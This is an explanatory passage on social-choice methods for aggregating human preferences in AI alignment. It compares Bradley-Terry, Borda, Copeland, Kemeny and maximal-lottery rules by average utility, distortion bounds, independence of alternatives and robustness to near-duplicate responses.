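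Both assumptions imply strong stochastic transitivity, so if either is true, the Bradley-Terry, Copeland and Kemeny orders all converge to the true order given enough balanced data. If a Bradley-Terry fit still doesn't rank the Condorcet winner first after many thousands of comparisons per pair, neither assumption holds, perhaps because people want different things, and there may be no true order to recover.

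### Average utility

When people do want different things, one aim is to choose the item with the highest average utility, where utility measures how much a person values an item. A majority contest doesn't measure how much each person cares. In the five-voter profile, suppose the three voters who rank C > A > B value C at 1, A at x and B at 0. The other two value A at 1, C at 0 and B in between. C's average utility is 0.6 and A's is (3x + 2) / 5, so A is the better choice whenever x exceeds 1/3. The ballots are the same for every x between 0 and 1.

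Using Borda's rule amounts to guessing x from the rankings. The two voters who prefer A to C rank B in between, while the other three rank C directly above A, which suggests that the two care more about the choice between A and C. If the three voters' values for A are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, A has a higher average than C five times out of six. The guess is wrong if C's supporters think A is almost as bad as B.

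Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula for this guess. An item's Borda count is the percentile of its utility among a person's utilities for all the items, averaged over people. If those utilities roughly follow a bell curve, the percentile changes little at either extreme, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of utilities. This can stop a small group with extreme preferences from dominating, but it can also give too little weight to a group with urgent needs.

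Their example of neglect is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving the grant out benefits them slightly and harms low-income students a great deal. Mentioning it therefore gives higher average utility, but a Bradley-Terry fit scores the answer that omits it higher. If those are the only two options, a Condorcet rule makes the same mistake, because it also follows the majority.

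Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted order matches average utility if people's deviations from each item's average are independent and share one well-behaved distribution, such as a normal or uniform one. Under these conditions, a majority also prefers the item with the higher average utility in any pair, so the item with the highest average utility is the Condorcet winner and the fit ranks it first. The theorem therefore can't be used to defend fits that miss a Condorcet winner.

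Outside these conditions, either rule can fail. In the earlier example of an option that 60% of people value at 10 and the rest value at 0, the Condorcet winner had the highest average utility and the fit missed it. In the five-voter profile with x above 1/3, the fit's choice is better than the Condorcet winner.

More comparisons would not solve the problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, even for two annotators who each choose according to their own Bradley-Terry model. If A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, both annotators may score A 0.85 higher than B, or one may score A 13.8 higher and the other 0.41 lower. The preference share is the same in both cases, but A's average lead is 0.85 in the first and 6.7 in the second.

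Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating the disagreement instead. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the text of the responses explained 53% of the variation in scores when the training data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone. In another version, which ranked responses by the low end of the range, the harmful response scored higher in 13.4% of the jailbreak pairs, down from 25.1% with the ordinary model trained on the mixed labels.

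### Worst-case welfare

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. In their model, each user assigns every item i a utility u_i between 0 and 1, and prefers i to j with probability σ(β · (u_i − u_j)). A larger β means more reliable choices. A method's distortion is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility of what the method chooses, so 1 is perfect. It is calculated for the worst possible population, with unlimited comparisons.

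In this model, margins contain information about intensity. A user with a slight preference chooses the preferred item a little more than half the time, and a user with a strong preference nearly always does. But the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so shares understate strong preferences.

For example, suppose users choose an item worth 1 over an item worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, which makes β about 4.6. About 2.3% of users value one special item at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special item at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Every pair then splits evenly, so someone who sees one comparison per user can't tell which item is special. Its average utility is 0.0229, and that of each other item is 0.0098, so choosing another item gives a ratio of 2.34. With many items, no method can guarantee a distortion below

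(β / 2) · k, where k = (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

If each user provides several comparisons, the same limit applies to every rule that rarely chooses an item that loses all its majority contests. Maximal lotteries, the rule behind Nash learning, reach this limit exactly, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls them optimal in this sense.

| Rule | Upper bound on distortion | Bound when β is about 4.6 |
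|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | (β / 2) · k | 2.34 |
| Copeland | β · k | 4.69 |
| Borda, and so a balanced Bradley-Terry fit | β · k | 4.69 |

The lottery therefore guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average utility, and the other two rules guarantee at least 21%. Gölz and colleagues' original bound for Borda was the square of the lottery's bound, or 5.50 here. Alipour and Goyal later proved the bound in the table, although the original is tighter when β is below about 3.8. Gölz and colleagues also show that with three or more items, Borda's worst case is worse than the lottery's at every β, so the gap between the two is not just a result of loose proofs.

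A Condorcet winner has a better guarantee than the one the table gives for Copeland's rule. Alipour and Goyal show that if an item wins at least half its comparisons with the best item, the best item's average utility is at most (β / 2) · k times that item's. A Condorcet winner always meets this condition. Copeland's larger bound covers cases where its winner loses to the best item but beats a third item that beats the best one.

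In 1958, Duncan Black proposed choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. With β at 4.6, that rule's distortion would be at most 2.34 when a Condorcet winner exists and 4.69 when none does. These bounds are a good welfare argument for choosing the Condorcet winner when one exists, but the argument has limits.

Distortion is a ratio, so it can be large even when little utility is lost. In the example with the special item, choosing badly lowers the average user's utility by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alipour and Goyal acknowledge that people in the model compare items by differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio of utilities. A method with worse distortion could lose less utility in the cases that matter most.

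The comparison also depends on choices being noisy. All three bounds grow without limit as β rises. In the classical model, where voters always choose what they value more and each voter's utilities sum to 1, Borda and Copeland have no finite bound. Plurality, which counts only first choices, has the best guarantee of any deterministic rule in that model. In the noisy model, it does far worse than Borda and Copeland because similar items can split the vote.

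The lottery's advantage also comes partly from randomness. Alipour and Goyal prove that for large β, any deterministic rule that uses margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 0.625β, compared with about 0.5β for the lottery.

The difference between methods can be much larger when developers also limit how far training moves an AI system from a reference system, as they do in RLHF. Nash learning keeps the same bound relative to the best system within the limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, most comparisons involving response a or b are against a third response, c. The reference system almost never produces c, and the limit keeps c rare after training. The result therefore depends on the scores of a and b, which mostly reflect how each did against c. These scores lead training to favor b, although a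 has far higher average utility.

This failure requires a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference system produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be without that mismatch. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed β.

A group can also do badly when the average is high. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole, not its subgroups. Learning a separate lottery for every combination of K overlapping groups could mean solving up to 2^K learning problems, each with less data.

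### Adding and removing options

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the order of two items to depend only on how voters order those two. Bradley-Terry fits violate it, since removing B from the five-voter profile changes the winner from A to C.

Copeland's and Kemeny's rules violate the condition too. In the symmetric cycle, whichever item a rule puts first loses to one of the others by two to one once the third is removed. Any rule that always chooses one winner and follows the majority on two items therefore violates the condition. Arrow's impossibility theorem extends the problem to every rule that always returns a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and is not a dictatorship. A violation alone is therefore not a reason to prefer Copeland or Kemeny to Bradley-Terry.

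Removing items can change how each of these rules orders the rest, but under different conditions. If the majorities form a ranking without ties, the Copeland and Kemeny orders of the remaining items never change. A Condorcet winner also stays first under both rules when other items are removed, even if there is a cycle below it. Under the same conditions, removing items can change both the order and the first-place item in a Bradley-Terry fit, as it does in the five-voter profile.

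The four-item profile that separated Copeland's rule from Kemeny's contains a cycle. A beats B and C with a share of 0.70 each, B beats C with 0.60, B and C each beat D with 0.55, and D beats A with 0.70.

| Items | Bradley-Terry order | Copeland order | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | A > D > B > C | A = B > C = D | D > A > B > C |
| Without A | B > C > D | B > C > D | B > C > D |
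| Without C | D > A > B | A = B = D | D > A > B |
| Without D | A > B > C | A > B > C | A > B > C |

Removing C, which the Bradley-Terry fit ranks last, changes the fit's winner from A to D. Under Copeland's rule, removing C moves D from joint last into a three-way tie. The Kemeny ranking keeps the other three in the same order. Removing the first or last item from a Kemeny ranking always leaves a Kemeny ranking of the rest, because a better order of the rest would also have improved the full ranking. Removing an item from the middle can change the order a lot. For example, D falls from first to last when A is removed.

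Defenders of Borda's rule can reply that the third item is relevant. Alipour and Goyal cite Maskin's proof that only Borda's rule meets a weaker form of independence along with other natural conditions. Under this weaker form, the order of two items can also depend on how many items each voter places between them, which may indicate how strongly the voter prefers one. Under the measurement reading, results against B are also evidence about the quality of A and C. But the number of items in between is a poor guide to strength of preference if the list contains many near-copies of one item.

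### Near-copies and a reweighted loss

Social choice theorists call items clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. B and C are clones in the four-item profile. A beats each of them easily and D loses narrowly to each, so including both helps A. If only one of them is included, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks D first. Someone who wanted A to win could therefore add a copy of B. RLHF could also include clones by accident, because AI systems often produce similar responses.

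Clones can also change the Kemeny winner. In the twenty-voter cyclic profile, the Kemeny ranking puts A first by overruling C's two-vote majority over A. If we replace A with three copies, C has a two-vote majority over each copy, so overruling all three means overruling a total of six votes. The Kemeny ranking instead overrules B's four-vote majority over C, which puts C first. Copies of other items can't displace a Condorcet winner, because it beats the copies too. Maximal lotteries satisfy independence of clones in general.

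Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extend the idea to nearly identical items. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an item close enough to an existing one changes the fitted scores as little as we like and gives the two items nearly equal scores. They measure closeness by the distance between feature vectors and assume that each annotator gives similar items similar scores. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss with the usual penalty is not robust, even with exact preference shares.

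Their solution multiplies the loss on each pair by w_i · w_j, where w_i is the fraction of all possible items that lie closer to i than to any other item in the data. Suppose the possible items fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an item at (0.9, 1) gives it a weight of 0.395 and lowers the weight of its neighbour at (1, 1) to 0.025. The other two weights change slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. They prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones.

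The weighted fit ranks items by Σ w_j · p_ij, the same kind of weighted Borda score that results from sampling pairs of responses at random. Here the weights reflect how distinctive an item is instead of how often a system produces it. In the four-item profile, if B and C split one item's weight equally, D scores 0.55 and A scores 0.50, so D comes first, as it does without C.

Reweighting protects against duplicates but does not make the fit rank the Condorcet winner first. In the five-voter profile, A stays ahead of C as long as B has more than one fifth of the total weight. If the three items are equally distinctive, each has one third of the weight, so the weighted fit is the same as the ordinary one.

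To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Under the standard loss, adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, while under the weighted loss the average rewards stayed roughly the same. The test used one prompt and no human annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common clones are in practice. A developer would also have to choose the distance measure and the space of possible items, although the results were similar for the other spaces they tried.
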